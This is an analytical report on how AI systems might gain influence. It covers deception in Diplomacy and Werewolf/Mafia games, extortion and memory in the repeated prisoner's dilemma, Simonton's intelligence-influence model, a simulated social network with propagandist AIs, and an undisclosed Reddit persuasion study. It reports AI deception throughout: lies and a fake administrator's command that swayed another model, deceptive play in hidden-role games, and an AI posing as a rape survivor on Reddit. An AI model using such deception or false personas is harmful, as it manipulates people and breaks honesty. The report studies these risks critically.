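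In another experiment, a model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to win over six hostile powers, all controlled by Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies worked much better than reasoned arguments or appeals to fairness. A fake administrator's command to obey changed the other model's attitude to Turkey more than twice as much as the best ordinary tactic. This is useful evidence about the security of AI agents that deal with one another, but people respond differently. In the British experiments, instructing AI to rely on facts and evidence made it more persuasive, and few people would obey a stranger who claimed to be their administrator.

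### Hidden-role games

In Werewolf, also called Mafia, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team. They eliminate someone each night, and each day the survivors discuss who is on that team and vote one person out. The hostile players know who their teammates are, while most of the others know only their own role. Players have no armies to manoeuvre, so success depends much more on what people say and whom they believe than it does in Diplomacy.

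*CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao et al., 2026) tested a Werewolf program with human players. The program watches them on video and speaks through an animated face. In training, it had to guess another player's role and list its evidence. A second model then deleted a piece of that evidence from the record of the game and guessed again. If the guess stayed the same, the evidence hadn't mattered, and the program lost part of its reward. After training, the program identified 32.6% of roles correctly, compared with 22.4% for a simpler program built on the same language model.

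Sixteen volunteers played five games each, each time as the only human among five players. CaM-Wolf won 46.8% of its games and the humans won 45.2% of theirs. With 80 human games, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the 1.6-point difference is no evidence that the program was better. Six volunteers had never played before, and everyone's chances depended on their teammates.

The votes are more informative about influence. People voted against CaM-Wolf in about one game in 20 and against the simplest program in almost nine games out of ten, so CaM-Wolf evidently avoided suspicion better. But people had only one vote and often had a more suspicious-looking program to use it on, so we can't tell how well CaM-Wolf would deceive a group of experienced human players.

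Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) claim in *Hidden in Plain Text* that language models deceive better than humans in Mafia. They had GPT-4o play 35 games against copies of itself and compared the transcripts with those of 28 games between people. Another model, GPT-4-Turbo, read each transcript up to a given day and tried to name the two mafia members. It named at least one correctly in 52% of the AI transcripts and 59% of the human ones.

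This is weak evidence for the claim. The percentages combine several readings of the same games, and with so few games a gap of six or seven points could easily be due to chance. The transcript of an average AI game also contained about 30,000 words, compared with about 430 for an average human game, so GPT-4-Turbo may have found fewer clues in the AI games because it had much more to read. Finally, no human tried to catch the AI players, who only had to fool one another.

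The largest results in this field involve no people. *Game Arena* (2026) ranks models on 31,472 games of Werewolf, with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at the top. Its method separates a model's skill in each role from the luck of being assigned an easy role, and both Gemini models did well as werewolves and as villagers. The ranking compares models well, but a model can lead it by exploiting weaknesses that humans don't share. *Beyond Survival* (2025) similarly criticizes the field for relying mostly on games between AI agents and having few good records of human play.

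Most of these games also begin with strangers, whereas people who play together every week learn one another's habits. They may notice that a friend talks more when she is lying. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) lets language models remember earlier games against the same opponents in Avalon, another hidden-role game. The models can then develop reputations that depend on their role, such as being cautious when good and aggressive when evil. A player with a perfect record of past games could use such habits to identify liars, unless the liars know about the record and change how they play.

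## What memory and prediction are worth in a repeated game

A game of Diplomacy mixes memory, prediction, talk and military planning, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to a win. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is simple enough for mathematicians to work out how much memory and prediction help a player. In each round, two players, Hana and Ivan, choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. They score 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0.

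In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so two selfish players get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each. If they play repeatedly, they can reward or punish each other's earlier moves. One well-known strategy, tit-for-tat, copies the other player's last move. Players can't talk, so they can influence each other only through their moves.

### Why a longer memory may gain nothing

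It seems obvious that a player who remembers every round should do better than one who remembers only the last. But Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that this is not always so. Suppose Hana follows a fixed rule that depends only on the last round, while Ivan remembers the last thousand. The argument goes like this:

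1. Hana's probability of cooperating depends only on what happened in the last round. Nothing older that Ivan remembers can affect it.
2. Sort the rounds into four groups according to what happened just before: both players cooperated, only Hana did, only Ivan did, or neither did. In each group, work out how often Ivan cooperates. Suppose that after mutual cooperation he looks further back, and cooperates 90% of the time if Hana has been behaving well and 50% if she hasn't. If the two situations are equally common, his average is 70%.
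3. Now replace Ivan with a forgetful player who cooperates 70% of the time after mutual cooperation, and who uses Ivan's averages in the other three groups too.
4. Since Hana doesn't respond to older rounds, every combination of moves occurs as often as before. Both players' long-run scores stay the same.

Whatever Ivan does with his long memory, some short-memory strategy that picks its moves partly by chance would do equally well against Hana. A player with a short memory can still lose. If Hana cooperates every time, Ivan can score 5 points a round against her, but he doesn't need a long memory to do it.

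The proof assumes the game is the same in every round. Press and Dyson contrast this with bridge, where it helps to remember all the cards played. The proof also assumes the game goes on indefinitely. If Ivan knows that the 60th round is the last, he can defect in it without fear of punishment, but he has to count the rounds to do so. Finally, Hana's rule must be fixed and use only recent moves. If she bears a grudge about something that happened 20 rounds ago, Ivan may do better if he remembers it too.

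Dealings between people violate all three assumptions. A negotiation is more like bridge, because each offer changes what is left to discuss. People forget most of the words in a conversation, but they hold grudges and change their minds. The theorem therefore refutes the idea that better memory always gives a player more power, but it doesn't show that a year of stored conversations would be useless to an AI.

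### Enforcing an unequal split

Press and Dyson also showed how Hana can take most of the gains from cooperation, a strategy they call extortion. She needs to predict only that Ivan will adjust his play to raise his own score. In their example, she cooperates with the probabilities in the second column below. The third column shows how far each probability is from her last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In the last column, a player's "gain" is their score for the round minus the 1 point they would get from mutual defection.

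| Last round | Hana's chance of cooperating next | Change from her last move | Hana's gain − 3 × Ivan's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 |
| Only Hana cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 |
| Only Ivan cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 − 3 × (−1) = +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 |

Every number in the last column is 26 times the one to its left. Hana's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever, so in the long run the changes in the third column must average zero. The last column must then average zero as well, which means that

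(Hana's score − 1) = 3 × (Ivan's score − 1).

This argument holds however Ivan plays. Press and Dyson, who derived the result with more advanced algebra, also proved that he can't escape it by changing his strategy, even on every move.

If Ivan always cooperates, Hana cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and exploits him in the other 4. Their scores are

- Hana: (7 × 3 + 4 × 5) / 11 = 41/11 ≈ 3.73
- Ivan: (7 × 3 + 4 × 0) / 11 = 21/11 ≈ 1.91

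If Ivan never cooperates, Hana soon stops too, and both end up with 1 point a round. So if he cares only about his own score, he will cooperate every time, even though Hana gains three points for each extra point he earns.

The more she demands, the less he gains by cooperating. If she demands five times his gain, she can get up to 3.94 points and he can get 1.59. As her demand grows without limit, her best possible score approaches 4.33, but his approaches 1, where he has no reason to cooperate. Press and Dyson simulated an Ivan who changed his strategy slightly whenever doing so raised his score. He ended up cooperating fully in every run, though they did not prove that he always would.

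Hana can even fix Ivan's score exactly. Suppose she cooperates with a probability of 80% after mutual cooperation, 20% after mutual defection, and 40% otherwise. Ivan then averages 2 points whether he always cooperates or never does. This gives her no influence over what he does, because no way of playing raises his average. To steer him, she would have to change her rule in response to his behaviour. Press and Dyson suggest that she could reward some arbitrary pattern in his last 1,000 moves, which would require a long memory.

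Ivan can also refuse to be exploited if he realises that Hana might change her strategy. The game then resembles an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. By defecting every time instead of cooperating, Ivan gives up 0.91 points a round and lowers Hana's score by 2.73, so she has a good reason to offer him better terms. But if she has set her rule and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, his resistance achieves nothing. Her power comes from committing to her rule, which doesn't take much intelligence. A simple program that can't change its strategy might get more out of Ivan than a clever one that he knows could reconsider.

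### What people did when a program exploited them

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested this on 60 biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, for 50, 30, 10 or 0 cents a round. The researchers did not tell them how long the game would last or that they were playing a computer. Two programs were extortionate, and the stronger one enforced the same three-to-one split as Hana. The other two were generous. They always cooperated after mutual cooperation and sometimes cooperated even after the student had exploited them.

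The extortionate programs beat their human opponents, as the theory predicts. The stronger one earned 19.2 cents a round, while the students who faced it earned about 13 cents (based on their average take-home pay of €17.65, minus a €10 fee for turning up). But it would have earned about 37 cents a round if the students had always cooperated. The generous programs earned 23.5 and 23.7 cents a round, which was less than their opponents earned but more than the extortionate programs did, by over 18% on average.

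The students cooperated in only 34% of rounds against extortionate programs, compared with 68% against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion refused to cooperate at all. Against the stronger extortionate program, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents.

Hilbe and colleagues think that many students were defending fairness, and more than half of the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. Alternatively, 60 rounds may have been too few for students to learn that cooperating would earn them more. That wouldn't easily explain why they learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were equally complicated and rewarded cooperation similarly. But generous programs also make this easier to learn, because they offer cooperation first.

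Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, separated these explanations in an experiment with 256 students. They used the stronger extortionate program and the more generous one, and varied whether students knew they were playing a computer and whether they played 60 or 500 rounds. When students knew and played 500 rounds, the extortionate program earned 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. In half of its games in this group, the extortionate program averaged more than the 3 points a round that mutual cooperation gives. The students facing it cooperated in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100.

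Neither knowing that the opponent was a computer nor playing more rounds was enough by itself. Students who didn't know kept resisting extortion for 500 rounds, so lack of practice can't fully explain their resistance. Against students who knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs had about the same average score. People evidently need time to discover that giving in raises their own score, and they are more willing to give in when they don't think another person is exploiting them.

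This result complicates the case for rules that require AI systems to identify themselves. In the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, telling people that a partner was an AI made them feel less close to it, but in this game it made them easier to exploit. Disclosure may not have the same effect with a chatbot. Wang and colleagues' students had no reason to resent a program that followed a fixed rule, but people might resent an AI that talks, bargains and seems to know what it is doing.

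People also try extortion on one another, usually with less success. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that extortion worked only in games where it could be part of a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In other games, it ended cooperation. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortionate players earned less from the game itself than generous players did. Extortion became profitable only when the researchers added a €10 bonus for being competitive.

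In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, players who could replace their partner earned an average of 27.1 cents if they extorted and 22.1 cents if they didn't. The extortioners' partners earned only 16.1 cents. Because players chose whether to extort, the comparison doesn't prove that extortion raised their earnings, but their partners plausibly put up with it because they could be replaced. A company that can drop a supplier has this kind of power whether or not it uses AI to negotiate.

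### How many steps of "she thinks that I think"

Hana's extortion works without any forecast of Ivan's next move. In other games, a player wins by guessing exactly that, and may have to consider what the opponent is guessing. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to reason about what others believe and want. Rock-paper-scissors shows how it can go deeper and deeper. Suppose Hana has just played paper:

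- With no theory of mind, Ivan expects her to play paper again, so he plays scissors.
- At the first order, Hana realises that he expects paper and will play scissors, so she plays rock.
- At the second order, Ivan realises that she will reason this way, so he plays paper.

A machine could continue the chain of "I know that you know" much further than a person could. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) used simulated players to test how much that would help. The players competed at rock-paper-scissors, two five-option versions of it, and a bidding game. In the bidding game, each player had five tokens worth 1 to 5, and the higher token won each round. Players could use each token only once, so they had to plan ahead. All the players learned from earlier games, and those with theory of mind could switch to simpler reasoning when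 their predictions failed.

First-order players clearly beat players with no theory of mind, and in most cases second-order players clearly beat first-order ones. Third-order players had only a slight advantage over second-order ones. At the fourth order the advantage almost disappeared, and the faster learner usually won in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Adding more options did not change this pattern.

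Deeper reasoning stopped helping partly because it made the opponent harder to predict. When a second-order player could no longer predict a third-order one, it lost confidence in its reasoning and went back to simpler play, then switched again when that stopped working. The third-order player was therefore trying to model an opponent that kept changing how it played. A player can also choose at random, and then reasoning about its mind won't help an opponent.

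If people behave like these simulated players, an AI that reasons ten levels deep will gain little from the extra levels, because experiments suggest that people already use second-order reasoning in games. An AI could still gain by being right more often at the first or second level. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) found similar diminishing returns beyond the second order when simulated players traded with one another. In trade both sides can gain, so the pattern isn't limited to games where one player's win is the other's loss. But neither study included human players or let players persuade each other.

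Memory also mattered in these games. Players who learned quickly relied mainly on the latest round and soon forgot earlier ones, which made them easy to beat for an opponent with first-order theory of mind. Players who gave more weight to older rounds were harder to exploit. In further tests, de Weerd and colleagues found that players in simple games like rock-paper-scissors seemed to benefit more from remembering an opponent's past moves than from modelling the opponent's thoughts. In the bidding game, however, theory of mind had benefits that memory could not provide.

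### Remembering while doing something else

Even a strategy that requires remembering only the last round can be hard for a busy person to follow. Milinski and Wedekind (1998), in *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students play the repeated game either without interruption or with a turn of the card game Memory after every round. Without interruption, most students used "Pavlovian" strategies. The basic version repeats a move that worked well and changes one that worked badly, so a player has to remember both players' last moves. The other students used generous tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move but sometimes forgives a defection, so a player has to remember only that move.

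When the students also had to play the card game Memory, more of them used generous tit-for-tat. Those who kept to complex Pavlovian strategies did better in the prisoner's dilemma and worse at Memory, which suggests that the two tasks competed for the same limited capacity. But the students chose their own strategies, so those who kept to the complex ones may have cared more about the prisoner's dilemma.

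Results from later experiments differ on how much distraction matters. *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (2015) reports that people used strategies less well when a second task made them keep updating what they had in mind, but not when they only had to remember something. In *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2021), Mieth, Buchner and Bell found that people who classified tones while playing cooperated less and punished cheats less. The same researchers had concluded in *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations of Social Cooperation* (2016) that such tasks left the basis of cooperation unchanged.

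An AI system can keep track of a game like this while doing many other things, so it should have an advantage over a distracted person. That advantage comes from reliably remembering the last move or two, and a record of the previous thousand rounds would add nothing against an opponent like Hana.

### Where a long memory could still pay

Press and Dyson's theorem compares strategies the players already have, and doesn't cover how they find a good one. To find the short-memory strategy that matches his long-memory one, Ivan has to play or simulate enough rounds to calculate his averages. A record of past rounds can therefore help him discover a strategy that he could then use without the record.

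It is also useful to learn what kind of partner one is dealing with. Suppose Hana buys from two suppliers, and in each round she can pay promptly (cooperate) or late (defect). The first supplier delivers on time 90% of the time however she behaves. The second does the same after she has paid promptly, but always delivers late after she has paid late. Her average scores are:

| Hana's policy | First supplier | Second supplier | Average |
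|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay promptly | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Always pay late | 4.6 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Pay only the second promptly | 4.6 | 2.7 | 3.65 |

She can tell the suppliers apart by paying each of them late a few times and seeing whether they retaliate. She then has to remember whether each one did for as long as she deals with them. Remembering this one fact about each supplier gains her almost a point a round.

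*Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2019) tested a strategy named Gambler, which uses the opponent's first two moves as well as the last round. When a single strategy had to play against two different opponents, each of which remembered only the last round, Gambler did at least as well as the best short-memory strategy and often better. The opening moves helped it identify which opponent it was facing.

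A person with two suppliers hardly needs a computer to remember how each has behaved. Machine memory has a much larger advantage with ten thousand customers, because nobody can remember how each of them responded to a late delivery or a discount. Human staff with a good customer database could close much of that gap.

When both players are still learning, the one with more memory can earn slightly less than the other. Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022), in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, simulated players who tried out strategies at random and tended to keep those that earned more points. Some could respond to both players' last moves, while others could respond only to their partner's. In a game where a player who cooperates gives up 0.2 points and the partner gains 1, the player with less memory earned 0.40 points when the two kinds met, and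 the player with more earned 0.38. But two players with more memory earned 0.48 each when they played each other, compared with 0.38 each for two players with less.

Schmid and colleagues think that when cooperation requires a large sacrifice, players with fewer strategies to choose from discover sooner that they gain more by defecting. An AI that reasons about its options instead of trying them at random might not be slowed down by having more of them. The result is still a reason to doubt that the player with the better memory must gain more than the other, and it suggests that improving both players' memories could benefit both.

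Extortion is less attractive among many players, because extortioners do badly against one another. If two players both use Hana's rule, they eventually defect in the same round and never cooperate again. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) shows that in an evolving population, less coercive strategies replace extortionate ones. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) finds that evolution favours generous strategies.

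Long memory seems more useful in a population of players than in a game between two. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, compared 164 strategies and found that sophisticated ones with long memories outperformed many that do well in a two-player game. Some strategies trained by simulated evolution developed a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves by which they recognised copies of themselves. But Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in every setting. The benefit of memory therefore depends a good deal on who else is playing.

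Reputation gives memory another use, which the two-player theorem leaves out. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) points out that a player like Hana can't control games she isn't in. If Ivan can ask her earlier partners how she treated them, he may decide not to play with her at all, and she will get nothing from a rule that guarantees her three times his gain. An AI that dealt with millions of people could build a detailed record of each person, but those people could also tell each other how it had treated them.

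## Intelligence gaps and influence in groups

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, extra memory doesn't help a player against an opponent who responds only to the last round. Superior intelligence seems more likely to help in a group of people, because a clever member can solve the group's problems and explain the solutions. If influence kept growing with the intelligence gap between a member and the rest of the group, an AI far more intelligent than everyone else would have more influence than any person could.

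Research on human leaders offers only weak support for the idea that greater intelligence brings more influence. In 2004, Judge, Colbert and Ilies combined the results of earlier studies. According to *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017), they found a correlation of 0.17 between leaders' intelligence test scores and outcomes such as how effective other people thought they were. Squaring the correlation shows that about 3% of the variation in ratings is associated with intelligence. If both measures follow a bell curve, a leader in the more intelligent half has about a 55% chance of being in the better-rated half.

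The correlation may be low partly because employers promote able people, so leaders differ less in intelligence than the general population does. It may also be low because researchers fitted a straight line to a curved relationship. If ratings rise with intelligence up to a point and then fall, the rise and the fall partly cancel out.

### The best gap

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed such a curve in *Intelligence and Personal Influence in Groups* (1985). He started by assuming that people follow those who solve problems better than they do, so a person's influence depends on the share of the group they outscore. On an IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 16, someone with an IQ of 100 outscores 50% of people, someone at 116 outscores 84%, and someone at 132 outscores 98%. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his papers, Simonton says that extra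 intelligence hardly matters above an IQ of about 120.

He then added that people can't be influenced by what they don't understand, and assumed that they can't follow a speaker who scores more than one standard deviation above them. If a speaker influences only those who score lower but can still follow, the best IQ for influence is 108, only slightly above average.

Finally, he allowed for rivals. More intelligent members of the group can find mistakes in a leader's ideas and suggest better ones, so he subtracted the share of people who score higher. Let *z* be the number of standard deviations by which a person exceeds the group's average, and F(z) the share of the group that scores lower. Then

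influence = [F(z) − F(z − 1)] − [1 − F(z)].

The first bracket is the share who score lower and can follow, and the second is the share who might criticise.

| IQ | Score lower and can follow | Score higher | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7 |
| 116 | 34% | 16% | 18 |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 140 | 6% | 1% | 5 |
| 148 | 2% | 0% | 2 |

At the peak, a small rise in IQ loses as much as it gains. For a bell curve this happens when

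2e^(−z²/2) = e^(−(z−1)²/2),

and taking logarithms gives z = 0.5 + ln 2 ≈ 1.19, or 19 IQ points.

The IQ that gives a member the most influence depends on the average of the group, not of the whole population. In a group with an average IQ of 110, the most influential member should have an IQ of about 129. Simonton's estimates of the best gap between that member and the group average range from 8 to 20 points, with smaller gaps for groups that mainly want emotional support and larger ones for groups that want a problem solved.

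The weakest assumption is the cut-off for understanding, which implies that someone 15 points below the leader understands everything and someone 17 points below understands nothing. People also accept conclusions they can't understand, as patients do when they take a doctor's advice, yet under the formula the doctor has no influence over these patients.

### Ratings of clever managers

Antonakis and colleagues, including Simonton himself, carried out what they describe as the first direct test. They studied 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. Of these, 171 took a 12-minute intelligence test, and their average score was equivalent to an IQ of about 111. About eight subordinates, colleagues and bosses anonymously rated each manager on behaviour that people associate with good leaders, such as inspiring people, setting strategy and helping others do their work.

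The researchers assumed that the managers' subordinates had an average IQ of about 106. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, the best gap of 1.2 standard deviations is 18 points, so they predicted that ratings would peak at an IQ of 124. The actual peak was at about 120, close enough that the difference could be chance. Ratings rose steeply with IQ among managers near the average for clerical workers, levelled off around 120 and then fell. The curve was statistically significant at the 5% level for seven of the ten kinds of good leadership. Ratings of overall effectiveness and of satisfaction with the manager also peaked at about 120.

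After adjusting for personality, age and sex, a straight-line relationship with intelligence explained only another 0.5% of the variation in ratings. Allowing the line to curve added 3.4%. This supports the idea that earlier studies missed something by looking for a steady rise, although intelligence still explained fairly little of the variation.

The evidence for the fall is weaker than the evidence for the rise. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about 40 of the 171 managers had an IQ above 120. The researchers also fitted a parabola, and a parabola that bends downwards has to fall somewhere, so ratings that only levelled off could produce a similar curve. They didn't measure the intelligence of the people each manager led, so they tested the manager's IQ and not the intelligence gap in Simonton's theory. They also didn't ask whether people found the cleverest managers hard to understand,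 which is the theory's explanation for the fall.

A manager whom people rate poorly may still be good at the job. Antonakis and colleagues reanalysed Simonton's data on American presidents and found that estimates of the presidents' intelligence correlated at 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance. Yet the most brilliant presidents had won office by the narrowest margins. The psychologist Cecil Gibb concluded cynically in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand".

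### Would an AI be too clever to follow?

According to Simonton, people might not follow someone much more intelligent than they are because that person's solutions may be too sophisticated for them and that person's language may be too complex. Antonakis and colleagues add that the person may seem too cerebral to be one of the group.

A leader could simplify their solutions and language. Simonton assumed that leaders wouldn't, because less intelligent group members might feel patronised and more intelligent ones might think the leader unsophisticated. Antonakis and colleagues acknowledge that if everyone accepted the simpler message, understanding would no longer matter and influence would not fall at high levels of leader intelligence.

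An AI system can avoid this dilemma more easily than a manager who addresses a whole room. It could use a table of figures to explain a pension reform to an accountant and a story about his grandfather to explain it to her teenage son, and neither would see the other's version. Listeners seem to have been able to follow the AI that beat champion debaters by 4.6 points, since they thought its arguments were stronger at full speed than when it was slowed down. But those debates were about ordinary political proposals. It might be harder for an AI to explain a decision that depends on mathematics its listeners have never studied.

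Simonton's formula can show how much clearer explanations might be worth. Suppose a speaker can reach people up to *k* standard deviations below, instead of one. The best position is then

z = k/2 + (ln 2)/k.

If *k* is 2, the best IQ rises only from 119 to 122, but influence at the peak triples, from 19 to 57. If *k* is 4, the best IQ is 135 and influence reaches 94. Under these assumptions, someone near the peak gains much more from being easier to understand than from being cleverer. If everybody can follow, influence keeps rising as the gap widens, towards a limit of 100.

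Once an AI outscores everyone in the group and they can all follow it, more intelligence adds no influence, because the formula counts how many people it surpasses, but not by how much. This probably underestimates the influence of a system whose advice keeps improving, because people have less reason to check an adviser that is rarely wrong.

Better wording does less to make an AI seem like one of the group, because the AI still doesn't share a team's workload or lose its job when the team fails. Knowing that a partner was an AI made German students feel less close to it, but knowing that a chatbot was an AI didn't make it less persuasive about immigration. Being an outsider may therefore limit an AI's ability to lead a group more than its ability to persuade people.

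Even when an AI is more intelligent than everyone in a group, a member who can't find the flaw in its proposal can ask another company's AI to look for one. Simonton's formula would then have to include the second AI among the critics, and the first AI's lead over the humans would protect it less from criticism.

### AIs and humans in a simulated social network

One leader and a small team are a poor model of social media, where many AI accounts could try to influence people at once. Bossens, Feng and Ong (2024), in *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs*, simulated a network inspired by YouTube to see whether AIs would come to dominate it. No people took part. The main version had 10 "AIs" and 20 "humans", all of them simple programs, and worked as follows:

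1. Each agent holds a belief between 0 and 9, which might represent a position on a controversial issue. It posts messages on the same scale, and these need not match what it believes.
2. Each agent sees four messages at a time. It is more likely to see those from agents that are influential, close to it socially or geographically, or similar to it in their beliefs.
3. It may then change its belief. It is more likely to adopt a belief that is close to its own and comes from agents it trusts.
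4. After every 50 steps, an evolutionary algorithm adjusts the agents' posting strategies. It favours those that attracted more views, with a small penalty for posting things the agent doesn't believe.

The third rule gives each belief that an agent sees a score of

e^(5 × total trust in the agents who posted it / distance from the current belief),

and the chance of adopting the belief is proportional to this score. Suppose Jamila's belief is 4. An account she trusts at 0.4 posts a 3, and two AIs she trusts at 0.5 each post a 0. The score for 3 is e^(5 × 0.4 / 1) = 7.4, and the score for 0 is e^(5 × 1 / 4) = 3.5. She is about twice as likely to move to 3, although the AIs have more of her trust between them, because 0 is much further from what she already thinks.

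The researchers could give the AIs four advantages. The AIs could post twice as often as humans, adjust their strategies five times as often, or start with more influence over what others saw. The researchers could also turn them into propagandists by fixing their belief at 0.

| AIs' advantage | AIs' share of views | Humans who believed 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 5% |
| Faster adjustment | 36% | 5% |
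| More frequent posting | 49% | 5% |
| More influence on what others saw | 68% | 4% |
| Belief fixed at 0 | 34% | 48% |
| All four | 84% | 49% |

With no advantages, the AIs got about a third of the views, in line with their share of the population. All four advantages together raised this to 84%, mostly because the AIs had more influence on what others saw and because they posted more often. Adjusting strategies faster, the model's closest equivalent to quickly learning what works on an audience, added only about two percentage points.

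The extra views had almost no effect on what the simulated humans believed. AIs with a fixed belief and no other advantage converted 48% of the humans, and the other three advantages raised this to only 49%. The AIs succeeded because they never changed their minds while the humans could. Ten stubborn humans would have had the same effect, since the simulated humans ran on the same kind of program as the AIs.

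Results also varied widely around the average of 49%. Bossens and colleagues tried four rules for how agents' trust in one another changes. The share of humans who ended up believing 0 was 72% when trust never changed, 22% when it changed at random, and 35% when agents came to trust those who attracted more views and posted what they really believed.

Network size mattered even more. In a version with 100 AIs and 200 humans, AIs with all four advantages still got 79% of the views, but only 12% of the humans believed 0. About 10% believed it when the AIs had no advantages, which is what an even spread over ten beliefs would give. The propaganda therefore added about 44 percentage points in the small network and 2 in the large one, even though a third of the agents were AIs in both. The researchers think humans in the larger network learned from a wider variety of sources. They ran the larger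 version only three times for each set of conditions, but the results varied little.

Bossens and colleagues describe their model as a way to explore plausible mechanisms and warn that it may not match how real users behave, so these numbers are not forecasts for a real platform. The researchers chose the size of each advantage, so we can't use the model to predict how visible AI accounts will be. Making the AIs more visible was also almost certain to get them more views. The agents exchange numbers rather than arguments, so an AI can't win anyone over by knowing more or explaining something well.

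The rule for changing beliefs is also too simple. Under it, each extra message from a trusted source makes a belief more attractive, but people may become suspicious when too many voices agree. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five chatbots that all took the same side. The content was the same whether one chatbot presented it or several divided it up. People felt more pressure to agree with several chatbots than with one, and changed their opinions more. But five chatbots had no more effect than three, and more of the people who faced five rejected the arguments and moved further away from the chatbots' position.

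Bossens and colleagues say platforms should limit the influence of AI by restricting how often a channel can post, stopping people from running multiple accounts and recommending a wider variety of sources. In their model, limits on posting would reduce the AIs' share of views but do little about propaganda. Variety had a larger effect on beliefs. In the small network with unchanging trust, the share of humans who believed 0 rose from 72% to 85% when each agent took its beliefs from fewer of the others.

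## Influence on people outside the laboratory

The simulated users in Bossens and colleagues' network couldn't get bored or take offence. In November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich began testing AI persuasion on real Reddit users without telling them. They used r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

### A secret test on Reddit

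During the four-month test, an AI wrote comments that argued against people's posts, and a researcher checked each comment before it appeared. For some posts, a second AI first read the person's earlier posts and guessed their age, race, gender, location and politics, so that the first could tailor its comment to them. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the AI also posed in some comments as a rape survivor, as someone who worked with trauma patients, or as a Black person who opposed Black Lives Matter.

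Users of the forum can give an award to a comment that changes their mind, and the researchers counted these awards, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash* reports that the AI's personalised comments won an award 18% of the time and its unpersonalised comments 17%, compared with about 3% for human users. The personalised AI did better than 99% of the people in the comparison.

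The researchers told the forum's moderators what they had done, the moderators told the forum's other users, and the researchers abandoned the study amid the criticism that followed. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. The critics objected to the lack of consent and the false identities, and these objections did not depend on the figures being wrong.

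The figures are still weak evidence. The researchers compared the AI with other commenters on the forum, many of whom were probably not trying very hard. The AI could also invent a painful personal experience, which an honest human would not do. An award shows that someone said they had changed their mind, but not how large the change was or whether it lasted.

Missing data are another problem. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts, discarded those that had since disappeared, and analysed the remaining 478. If people who were unimpressed or annoyed deleted their posts more often, the success rate is too high. In the worst case, where nobody who deleted a post had changed their mind, a rate of 18% among the surviving posts would be

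0.18 × 478 / 1,061 = 8%

of all posts. That is still well above 3%, although the human figure may have problems of its own.

The comparison between personalised and unpersonalised comments is fairer, because AI wrote both kinds for the same forum. Their results differed by one percentage point. The two kinds shared at most 478 posts, so the margin of error is at least seven points either way. The result is consistent with the small benefit of personalisation in the experiments on British politics, but doesn't confirm it.

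### Scam messages

In phishing, a scammer pretends to be a trusted sender to get someone to click on a harmful link. In spear phishing, the message also includes personal details about the target. Researchers at Brigham Young University compared phishing messages written by AI with ones written by people. The Utah news outlet KSL reports that the AI messages fooled people about 28% of the time and the human ones 21%. Participants could tell whether a human or an AI had written a message 52% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

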